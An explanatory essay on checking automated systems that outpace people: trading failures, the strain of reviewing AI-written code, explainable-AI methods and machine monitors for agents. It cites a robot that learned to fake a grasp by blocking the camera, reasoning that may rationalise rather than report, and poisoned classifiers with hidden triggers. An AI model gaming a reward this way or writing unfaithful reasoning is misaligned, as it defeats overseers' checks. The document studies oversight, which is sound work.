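# Explainable AI and machine monitors: checking systems that work faster than people can

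## Why people cannot check machines at the speed they work

Human oversight of automated systems depends on a person being able to look at what a machine has done, or is about to do, and stop or correct it. Computers now place share orders, score loan applications and write software faster, and in greater quantity, than the people responsible for them can follow. There are three competing responses. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for producing explanations, which are accounts that let a person understand why an AI system gave a particular output. The second response is to add a monitor, another automated system that reads the first one's actions, reasoning or internal signals and flags or blocks some of them. The third, more cautious response is to limit machines to what people can follow and accept some loss of speed or performance.

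The problem is older than modern AI, as a failure of ordinary software at Knight Capital, a trading firm in Jersey City, shows. On 1 August 2012 the firm flooded the US stock market with orders that nobody had meant to place. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had just installed new code incorrectly in the program that routed its orders, which set off a defective function that had been left in the program since 2005. Over 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million, or roughly 1,500 orders and $170,000 a second. The Los Angeles Times (2013), in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, reported that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Quimbee's case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas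 LLC*, describes Knight's technicians looking for the fault while the orders kept going out; the firm's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, so it could not stop orders by itself.

People face three separate obstacles in checking fast machines, and solving one may not help with the others. Delay means the act is over before a person can react. Volume means there are more acts than the available people can read. Opacity means a person who has the act in front of them and time to study it still cannot tell why the machine did it or whether it was right. Knight suffered badly from delay and volume but hardly at all from opacity, since any competent programmer could have read the faulty code. Some of the disaster had nothing to do with speed. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent 97 automatic emails pointing to an error, and nobody at Knight acted on them.

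### Delay

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described this obstacle half a century before Knight ran into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that even if people can eventually understand any machine they build, they may take longer to do so than the machine takes to run. Their criticism of it therefore "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". The argument applies to any machine that is fast enough, even if it is not clever. A driver who cannot react before the car hits a wall has no effective control of it, however good the brakes.

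Wiener also saw that an operator needs information about where a process is heading, as well as a working off switch. He compared an operator without this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. He also drew a comparison with the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Knight's technicians were in much the same position. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, people had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

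*Science* published the article on 6 May 1960. Exactly fifty years later, in what traders call the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell about 600 points in roughly five minutes, taking its loss for the day to almost 1,000 points, and then regained most of the 600 within another twenty minutes or so. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets, published their reconstruction at the end of September, almost five months after a crash and recovery that had lasted less than half an hour.

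Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even an attentive expert posted beside the machine in advance has "an impossible task". In her account, a designer hands decisions to a computer because it can make them more quickly than a person, take more factors into account and apply its criteria more accurately. The designer then asks a person to watch that the computer is doing this properly. To check each decision as it happens, that person would have to do the computer's job at the computer's pace, and the firm bought the computer because people could not do that. The operator can therefore judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable on the whole. But if the firm automated because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail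 when the two disagree.

Monitoring a machine is hard even when it works slowly. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over in an emergency is no easier. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor responding to an alarm has had no such preparation.

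Bainbridge made two recommendations that anticipate much of the present dispute. The first, which points towards machine monitors, was to provide a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, whatever the investment. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. The second, which points towards machines that people can follow, applies when a human must check the computer's decisions in detail. The computer must then use methods and work at a rate that the human can follow, even if a better technical method exists.

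### Volume

Even when nothing is urgent and every mistake is reversible, somebody still has to find the mistakes, and the growing use of AI agents makes that a larger job. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents as systems that can independently take actions to pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. A language model plans a step, acts through its tools (by running code or sending a message, for example), observes the result and then plans the next step. To find out what an agent did, a reviewer reads its transcript, which is the stored record of its reasoning, actions and results, and a busy agent produces a great deal of transcript to read.

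If a company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour and a careful review of each action takes five minutes, every hour of their work requires 5,000 minutes of review. The company therefore needs 84 people reviewing without a break to keep the queue from growing. If the agents run day and night and the reviewers work forty-hour weeks, it needs about 353 reviewers. That figure doesn't allow for holidays or for the loss of concentration that Bainbridge describes after half an hour.

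In principle, a firm willing to pay can solve this problem by hiring more reviewers, ten times as many for ten times as many actions. It can save money by reading only a sample. If reading every action would take a hundred people, five can read one in twenty. This gives a decent estimate of how often the agents go wrong, but any single disastrous action has a 95% chance of going unread.

Hiring more reviewers does not shorten the delay, however, because each review still takes just as long. In the example, about 83 actions are under review at any given moment, and all of them have already taken effect unless the company holds each one back until somebody approves it. Holding them back restores control, but a machine that could act within a second then takes at least five minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a bank transfer, but it makes the machine useless for steering a car.

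Software development offers the best record so far of what organisations do when work grows faster than the number of people available to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure was the pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a programmer submits for review before it merges into the shared code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In the last month, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, and the company labelled around 90% of them AI-authored. Across the company, the volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced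 about twice the load.

The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of its pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment about doubled. The steady rate of commenting looks a lot like a limit on reviewers' attention. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, may explain some of the approvals without comment, but lack of time would produce the same pattern. Reviewers did not single out AI code for easy approval. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review and took about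 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, though the share rejected or abandoned rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before, which counts against the idea that thin review let through a lot of code so bad that it soon had to be removed. People who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

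But a change is reverted only when somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the right fix. The revert rate therefore leaves out security holes that no one has found and modules that no one will understand next year, and the reviewers best placed to notice such problems are now reading less. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times with AI use while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the share of pull requests reverted fell even though the number of reverts rose. They report only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and they cannot rule out more defects, incidents or maintenance work. The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because passing a laxer review shows less about a pull request.

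This is one company, which is enthusiastic about AI and has no cap on its AI budget. Studies of other code give a mixed picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Humans formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. For the heavily automated contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only repositories that stayed active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in the open-source projects it examined, most pull requests that people produced together with AI closed without explicit review. By contrast, *3100 Opinions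 on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the median project almost nothing merges unreviewed, whether a human or an agent wrote it.

Some of the conflict probably comes from how the rates are calculated. *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project first, so that the largest projects do not dominate the result. Most projects could be careful while a few very busy ones leave most of their code unread. The paper also found signs of sensible triage. Among projects that skip reviews, agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69% of the time, but their bug fixes only 25%. So review has not collapsed everywhere, and the collapse seems to be worst where automation is heaviest.

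### Opacity

Even a reviewer with only one decision to check and plenty of time may be unable to make sense of it. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, examined systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, card-fraud detectors and credit scores, and distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep the workings secret, the person examining them may lack the technical training to understand them, or the opacity may come from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they must operate to be useful.

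If a bank refuses a loan and hides its scoring formula, a court can order the bank to disclose it. If the applicant cannot read code, an expert can read it for them. But if the score comes from a model that has adjusted millions of numerical weights to fit the record of past loans, the expert can see every weight and still find no reason for the refusal, because nobody wrote a rule for refusing applicants of this kind. Hiring more experts does not help here, just as it did not help with delay, because eighty-four experts would know no more than one.

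Bainbridge's operator at least had rules to check against, because her argument assumed decisions that engineers could fully specify. Wiener had already seen the beginnings of the newer problem in draughts programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He warned that such techniques leave designers without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He still expected that understanding to come eventually, but no one can promise that it will for models with billions of weights.

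People can test many results without knowing how the machine reached them, and opacity matters less where the test is easy. Reid and colleagues observe that programs can verify the output of software agents automatically and that errors in code surface quickly, whereas a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work, and a long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with.

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People can read this text without any mathematics, but reading it takes time, and each page adds to the amount that a person or machine has to read. The text also makes the model less opaque only to the extent that the written reasoning matches the process that produced the output.

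## The case for machines that explain themselves to people

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and shows a loan officer why. If the main reason is that the applicant earns too little to make the repayments, the officer can let the refusal stand. If the main reason is the last digit of the application number, the officer knows that something has gone wrong without having to work out whether the applicant would repay. Supporters of explainable AI argue mainly that people who can see a system's reasons only have to recognise a bad one, and don't have to redo the computer's work to check it, as Bainbridge's operator did.

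Explanations are most useful where people cannot check the output itself. Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point to Xu (2021), in *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem*. Anyone can see that a picture labelled "dog" shows a cat, but nobody can tell just by looking whether a forecast that a pupil will fail to graduate on time is correct. Ghani imagined a medical model whose predictions depended heavily on the day of the week patients entered hospital. Doctors who saw that would either distrust the model or ask what the hospital was doing differently on those days.

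Researchers have used explanations to find real faults in AI systems. According to Oregon State University, Fuxin Li, a computer scientist there, applied an explanation algorithm to a neural network trained to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The network was relying partly on a large letter R, which only marks the right-hand side of the image.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a program to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages from elsewhere, the program's accuracy fell to 57.3%, when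 guessing would have given 50%. A second version, trained without many of these accidental clues, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the wrong program.

The argument holds only if the explanation is true and the reader knows the subject well enough to recognise a bad reason. Even then, an absurd reason is strong evidence that a prediction is unreliable, but a sensible reason is only weak evidence that it is right, because a model can weigh sensible factors badly. Ghani admits that where a machine predicts better than people can, people may not understand the matter well enough to judge its explanation.

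### The DARPA programme

Much of the early demand came from officials who had to answer for a machine's advice. After Jason Matheny joined IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, in 2009, he asked analysts there whether they would use a model that forecast political instability, weapons tests and disease outbreaks. They said they would if they could explain the model to a decision-maker such as the Secretary of Defense, according to Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*.

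In May 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI under David Gunning. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to users, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. An analyst deciding which of a program's alerts to pursue, or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle, needs to know when the system tends to fail and how to correct it, as well as the reason for each decision.

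Early AI systems worked by explicit logical steps and could print them out. Users often found this unhelpful, and the approach is hopeless for neural networks. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who led one of the DARPA projects, told Scientific American that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node, and that people could not understand the result. A usable explanation therefore has to leave out almost everything, and its value depends on whether it keeps the part that mattered.

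DARPA paid eleven teams to try three strategies, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified neural networks to learn features people could recognise. Others built interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow. The third strategy, model induction, treats the system as a black box. "You experiment with it and try to infer its behavior," Gunning told Scientific American. A programmer might cut up a picture of a cat, feed the network one piece at a time, and see whether the tail, the paws or something unexpected leads it to answer "cat".

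The programme ended in 2021 without a universal method, and its managers concluded that different users need different explanations. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Gunning's successor, Matt Turek, summarised user studies with 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases, and the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. The preference is weak evidence for XAI because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them, and later experiments have tested preference and usefulness separately.

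DARPA had also assumed that the most accurate methods are usually the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call notional, meaning that it doesn't plot measurements. Ghani told Xu that people often repeat the claim without empirical evidence. One of the programme's own results is modest evidence against it. Turek reports that a technique built from explanation algorithms corrected an image classifier's mistakes by comparing the evidence behind its answer with evidence from its training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, and by 1.4 percentage points on both dogs and aircraft.

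### Shapley values

One widely used way to explain a prediction is to divide the credit for it among the model's inputs, called features. The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players has won together (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

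For example, a model might score loan applicants from 0 to 1. Before it has any information about an applicant, its expected score is 0.2. Her income alone brings the score to 0.5, her low level of debt alone brings it to 0.3, and the two together bring it to 0.8. The total rise is 0.6, but the amount credited to income depends on which fact is added first. The Shapley value of income is the average of the amounts credited to it over every possible order.

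| Order in which the facts arrive | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Income gets 0.4 and debt 0.2, which add up to the 0.6 rise. For *n* features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

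Here *N* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features each fraction is one half, so the formula gives the averages in the table.

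Lundberg and Lee show that averaging over orders is the only rule of this additive kind with three properties that a user would probably want. The credits plus the starting value must equal the model's actual output. A missing feature must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, that feature's credit must not fall.

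Shapley values are unique only once the analyst has decided how to remove a feature from the model's input. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so the analyst has to fill it in, usually by averaging the model's output over other possible values. If the analyst treats features as independent when they are not, some of the resulting applicants will be unrealistic, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compared 24 algorithms and found that they differ both in how they remove features and in how they estimate the result. Two analysts can therefore get different Shapley values for the same refusal without either making an arithmetic mistake.

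The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the model's output for every subset of features, and *n* features have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact values at about twenty features. With more features, analysts can estimate the values by sampling orderings at random, though halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. *FastSHAP* (2021) aims to produce estimates fast enough for real-time use. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the exact calculation is easy if the features are independent, because a feature's credit is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. But a linear model hardly needs a separate explanation, and the computer scientist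 Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use simpler models of this kind.

Shapley values make a model less opaque by showing how much each input counted, but they don't show how the model combined the inputs. In the loan example, income alone adds 0.3 and debt alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.2 of the rise appears only when the model has both inputs, and the method splits it equally between them. A loan officer who reads "income 0.4, debt 0.2" cannot tell that a third of the rise came from the combination.

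### Local surrogate models

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a single decision. A complicated model may behave simply across very similar cases, just as a curved road looks straight over a few metres. The best-known version is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced.

LIME breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of altered copies, each with some parts missing, and runs them through the original model. Finally, it fits a linear formula to the answers, prioritising the copies closest to the original and keeping only a handful of parts. The weights in that formula are the explanation. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, a doctor might see that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and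 that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so outside examiners can use it without access to the model's internals. But it can still fail. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, removing patches will never reveal the reason, because every patch has that tone. And if the model's behaviour is complicated even for inputs close to the one being explained, no straight-line formula will match it. LIME can measure how well its formula fits the altered copies, which can give users some warning.

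LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the copies are weighted in one particular way. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights can break the rule that credits add up to the output, the consistency rule, or both. Their method, Kernel SHAP, instead uses the weights that produce Shapley values, which lets it estimate them with fewer runs of the model.

### Counterfactual explanations

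The loan applicant may care less about how much each variable contributed to the decision than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. Formally, the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same.

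To find a counterfactual, one searches for the most similar case that would have received a different decision, so the result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. A small change may be useless if the applicant cannot make it, such as a change to her age. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals in many cases, and mention combining variables that tend to change together, such as income and career. They propose that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, or learn what to change next time. None of these requires access to the model's internal logic.

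Zachary Lipton, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, told Xu that many explanation methods give people no information, but he made an exception for counterfactuals because they answer a specific question. A counterfactual only describes what the model's output depends on, which may be a foolish basis for a decision. Wachter and colleagues mention somebody who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. "You would have been trusted had you been born in January" would accurately describe that person's judgement.

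When there are many decisions to check, counterfactuals have an advantage over the other methods because they let the people affected do the checking. A bank that refuses 10,000 applicants cannot study every refusal, but each applicant can read one explanation and object if the reason is wrong. This catches only errors that somebody has a motive to report, and an applicant whom the model wrongly approves is unlikely to complain. It also catches errors late, because applicants learn about a mistake only after the bank has refused them.

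### Chain of thought

All three methods are hard to apply to large language models. If each word of a 1,000-word prompt counts as a feature, the number of subsets has 302 digits, so computing exact Shapley values is infeasible and even estimates require many runs of the model. Deleting words also leaves sentences that nobody would write. Lipton raised the same worry about images, where blacking out part of a picture may make it so unnatural that the model's reaction reveals little about how it handles ordinary pictures.

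A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. The model produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. If a tenant asks whether a lease allows subletting, the model may first write down the relevant clause, then an exception to the clause, and then its answer. Because the clause and the exception are already in the text when the model writes its answer, they can help produce that answer. If the tenant instead gets only an answer and then asks for the reasons, the model writes them after it has made its decision, so they cannot have helped produce it.

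Unlike LIME and Shapley values, an agent's written reasoning gives people an account in ordinary language that they can read before the agent acts. For example, an agent about to delete a folder may have written that it believes the files are duplicates. A reviewer who knows they are the only copies can then stop it.

But text can influence an answer without describing everything else that influenced it. Kate Saenko, a computer scientist whose work DARPA funded, raised this worry before today's language models existed, in Boston University's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible*. She observed that people rationalise their choices and can teach machines to do the same. A network might list ears, a tail and fur as its reasons for identifying a dog when it had learned that all white objects are dogs. The worry applies more strongly to language models because they learned to write from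 human text, which contains plenty of rationalisation. Experiments are needed to determine whether their written reasoning is truthful.

Chain of thought is also the longest of these explanations. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and writes 300 words of reasoning before each, a person reading 250 words a minute needs 20 hours to read one hour's output.

### Explaining less often, or earlier

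All four methods address opacity, but none removes the need for a person to read. In the earlier example of a company whose agents take 1,000 actions an hour, five-minute reviews required 84 people. Explanations that cut each review to one minute would reduce that to 17, but explanations that added a minute of reading would raise it to 100.

Even a perfect explanation comes too late for the fastest machines. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed up to three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a fairly simple model, and Knight's router would have sent more than 4,000 orders in that time. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took them about ten minutes. Faster methods and hardware have since cut the computing time, but people still take as long to read the explanation.

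Advocates would handle the volume by having software sort the cases and people study explanations only of the doubtful ones. If the software flags 2% of the company's 1,000 hourly actions, two people can spend five minutes on each flagged action. Turek recommends this arrangement for classifiers that an attacker has poisoned, meaning trained to go wrong whenever a hidden trigger appears. Automated systems would do the triage, and a person with an explanation tool would make the final decision. People affected by a decision can also flag it. Xu reports Bryan Routledge and Tae Wan Kim's argument that consumers should be able to demand an explanation of any decision that looks biased.

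Explanation by exception directs people's attention to errors and unusual cases, where the DARPA studies found explanations most useful. But it depends on bad decisions being flagged, and one that looks routine never reaches the person who could have caught it. Where software does the flagging, that software is already a machine monitor, so explanation becomes a second stage of machine monitoring rather than an alternative to it.

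The reply to the objection about delay is to explain the model before anyone uses it. Ribeiro and colleagues call the number of explanations a person is willing to look at the "budget". Their procedure explains a large set of sample cases and gives more importance to features that help explain more of them. It then picks the case that adds the most importance from features not yet covered, and repeats this until it has used up the budget. The resulting selection is guaranteed to cover at least 63% of the importance that the best possible selection would. Someone vetting the newsgroup program might read ten explanations, see "Posting" among the features, and send the program back before it had classified any real messages.

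Vetting a model before use comes close to Wiener's advice about machines that nobody can stop in time. It takes the same effort however many decisions the model goes on to make, and it can be thorough because nobody is waiting for an answer. DARPA's programme included a related use in which an autonomous system explains its behaviour in a review after the mission, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next time.

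Vetting in advance works to the extent that future cases resemble the sample. A representative sample is unlikely to reveal a poisoned classifier's hidden trigger, because the trigger is designed to appear rarely. DARPA's researchers instead searched for triggers by generating altered images until they found changes that set off the fault. Rare faults are harder to find in a language-model agent, because the same agent may fix code and negotiate with a supplier, and nobody can assemble a representative sample of tasks that its users have not yet thought of.

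## The case for machines that monitor other machines

When software chooses which cases people review, people can't catch errors in the cases it leaves out. Supporters of machine monitoring accept this dependence and let monitors do most of the checking. This reduces delay because the monitors run as fast as the systems they check, and it handles volume because a firm that doubles its agents can quickly double its monitors too. It addresses opacity only where a monitor can distinguish good results from bad without information about how the first system produced them.

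### AI Guardians

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016) called for a new class of oversight programs, named AI Guardians. It was written by Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at George Washington University, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted a second layer of AI systems to oversee the first, much as supervisors oversee workers and accountants check businesses.

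They gave three reasons why people could not do the job unaided. AI systems keep learning after release, so a system may stray from its programmers' guidelines, and nobody can follow the changes as they happen. The systems are also opaque in the ways Burrell had described. Finally, they act autonomously, as when an automatic emergency brake stops a car without the driver's input. Drivers were already complaining that these brakes stopped the car for no reason and kept it going straight when the driver tried to steer.

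The point about learning applies less to today's language models than to the self-driving cars the Etzionis had in mind, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed between releases. But developers release new models every few months, and an agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same.

The Etzionis described five kinds of guardian:

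- An interrogator works out why something went wrong, such as whether a run of drone crashes came from sabotage, bad design or a fault in the drones' software.
- An auditor reviews decisions, for example those of the programs that help choose treatments in intensive care.
- A monitor rides along in a self-driving car to make sure it doesn't learn to speed by copying other drivers.
- An enforcer acts on violations. If a military contractor ignores warnings that its computers are open to hackers, the enforcer alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its clearance.
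- An ethics bot infers a person's moral preferences from their past behaviour and instructs their machines to match, so an environmentalist's investment software might buy only green shares.

In current usage "monitor" covers most of these jobs, though not the ethics bot, which guides a machine and doesn't check it.

The Etzionis argued that a guard need not be cleverer than whatever it guards. Their example was a household circuit breaker, which is far less sophisticated than the electrical system it protects, yet is reliable and can be tripped by a person in an emergency. A breaker can be simple because it responds only to electric current, and too much current is dangerous whatever caused it. A guardian that compares a car's speed with the speed limit could be just as simple.

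Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, imagine a court that has found a bank's lending program to be biased against African Americans. The court must decide whether the programmers told the program to use race or whether it learned from the data to use race as a proxy for class, education and geography. They argue that no human expert could tell, so the court needs a second AI program to examine the first. They don't explain how the second program would recover reasons that the first doesn't record. Software could measure the effect of race by running thousands of matched applications through the lending program, but this wouldn't show whether anyone intended that effect.

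*Keeping AI Legal* also concedes that guardians will have to become smarter as the systems they oversee improve, and that people may have little choice but to use AI to check AI, because human intelligence is unlikely to keep pace. This is in tension with the circuit breaker, but the two positions are compatible if they apply to different tasks. A simple guard will be enough for a long time where a simple measurement reveals the danger, but other tasks need guards that improve along with the systems they oversee.

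### Checking and doing

The general argument for simple guards is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 might try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would find the first factor, 89, on the twenty-fourth attempt. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The gap grows with the size of the number. Nobody knows how to factor suitably chosen numbers many hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer in any practical amount of time, but a phone can multiply the factors almost instantly.

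If all of an AI system's work were much easier to check than to do, a weak and well-understood checker could supervise a far stronger system, and the stronger system's opacity would hardly matter. Some ordinary work comes close to this. For example, a school timetable may take days to draw up, but a short program can confirm within a second that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once.

Confirming that a long program has no hidden flaw is much harder. A single bad input proves that a flaw exists, but to prove that there is none, a checker has to show that the program works for every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers, a standard size in computing, has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 585 years. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program behaves correctly, but the proof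 covers only the properties they thought to specify. A programmer who wants to hide a flaw may have an easier job than the checker, because the programmer needs only one flaw to go unnoticed.

Finding the defective function in Knight Capital's router in advance would have meant examining a part of the program that nobody intended to use. Its effects were easy to detect, because the router was sending out millions of orders after receiving only 212. The SEC listed the lack of a control to compare the two numbers among Knight's failures. A router normally splits customers' orders into smaller ones, so some excess is expected. But even a check that allowed a hundred orders out for every order in would have tripped by the time the router had sent 21,200 orders, which took about 14 seconds at its average rate.

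Other tasks have no such test. Tallinn and Ngo note in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that experts in chess and Go already struggled to tell an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves. A move's value depends on what follows from it, and a checker would need to be nearly as strong as the player to work that out. They also describe an experiment in which a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The person could easily check the camera image, but faking a grasp in that image was easier than grasping the ball.

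One proposal for hard cases, known as debate, is to train two AIs to argue for opposite conclusions in front of a human judge. Each would have a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge would not have to find them alone. Tallinn and Ngo considered debate promising but speculative, because it still depends on how well people can judge accusations of deception.

### Automatic safeguards in trading

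Financial markets had machines checking other machines well before language models existed. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to apply controls to orders before they reach an exchange. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to exchanges with no filter, and the rule ended that practice. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the fault takes two minutes to detect, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

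Brokers had to comply with the rule from July 2011, a year before Knight's failure, and Knight became the first firm the SEC charged under it. Legally requiring a monitor evidently doesn't guarantee that it works. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms' failings, including setting unreasonable limits and relying on several separate controls without considering them as a whole.

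The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires checks at different stages of trading. A trading firm's software must block orders that fall outside set price limits or are unusually large. If a trading strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. During trading, software must alert staff within five seconds of an event that needs their attention, and the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. A separate system can replay the orders afterwards to look for market manipulation, and it normally has until the start of the next trading day to raise an alert. Manipulation may take longer to recognise because each order can look innocent by itself. The firm must review every year how well this system avoids false alarms and missed manipulation.

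Exchanges also have safeguards that halt trading for everyone at once. At 2:45:28 p.m. on the day of the Flash Crash, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in E-Mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. Many traders leave instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, so a fall can trigger sales that lower the price further. According to the IFM (2011), a financial-education body, the software is meant to prevent these instructions from pushing the price below a set range. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through.

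Trading resumed after five seconds, a long time for trading programs but a very short one for people. The official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), found that selling pressure had eased, buyers had shown more interest and prices then stabilised. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with the market's recovery. The company has an interest in that account, and a single episode cannot rule out that prices were about to turn anyway. Still, the halt was triggered by a dangerous pattern in trading and did not depend on an explanation of why prices were falling.

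These safeguards can use fixed rules because prices, sizes and counts are numbers that people can set limits on. An agent's actions rarely take that form. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives the example of a command that installs a software package, which may be what the task needs or may download malicious code. Only the context shows which, so the monitor has to be able to read it.

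### The stages of an agent monitor

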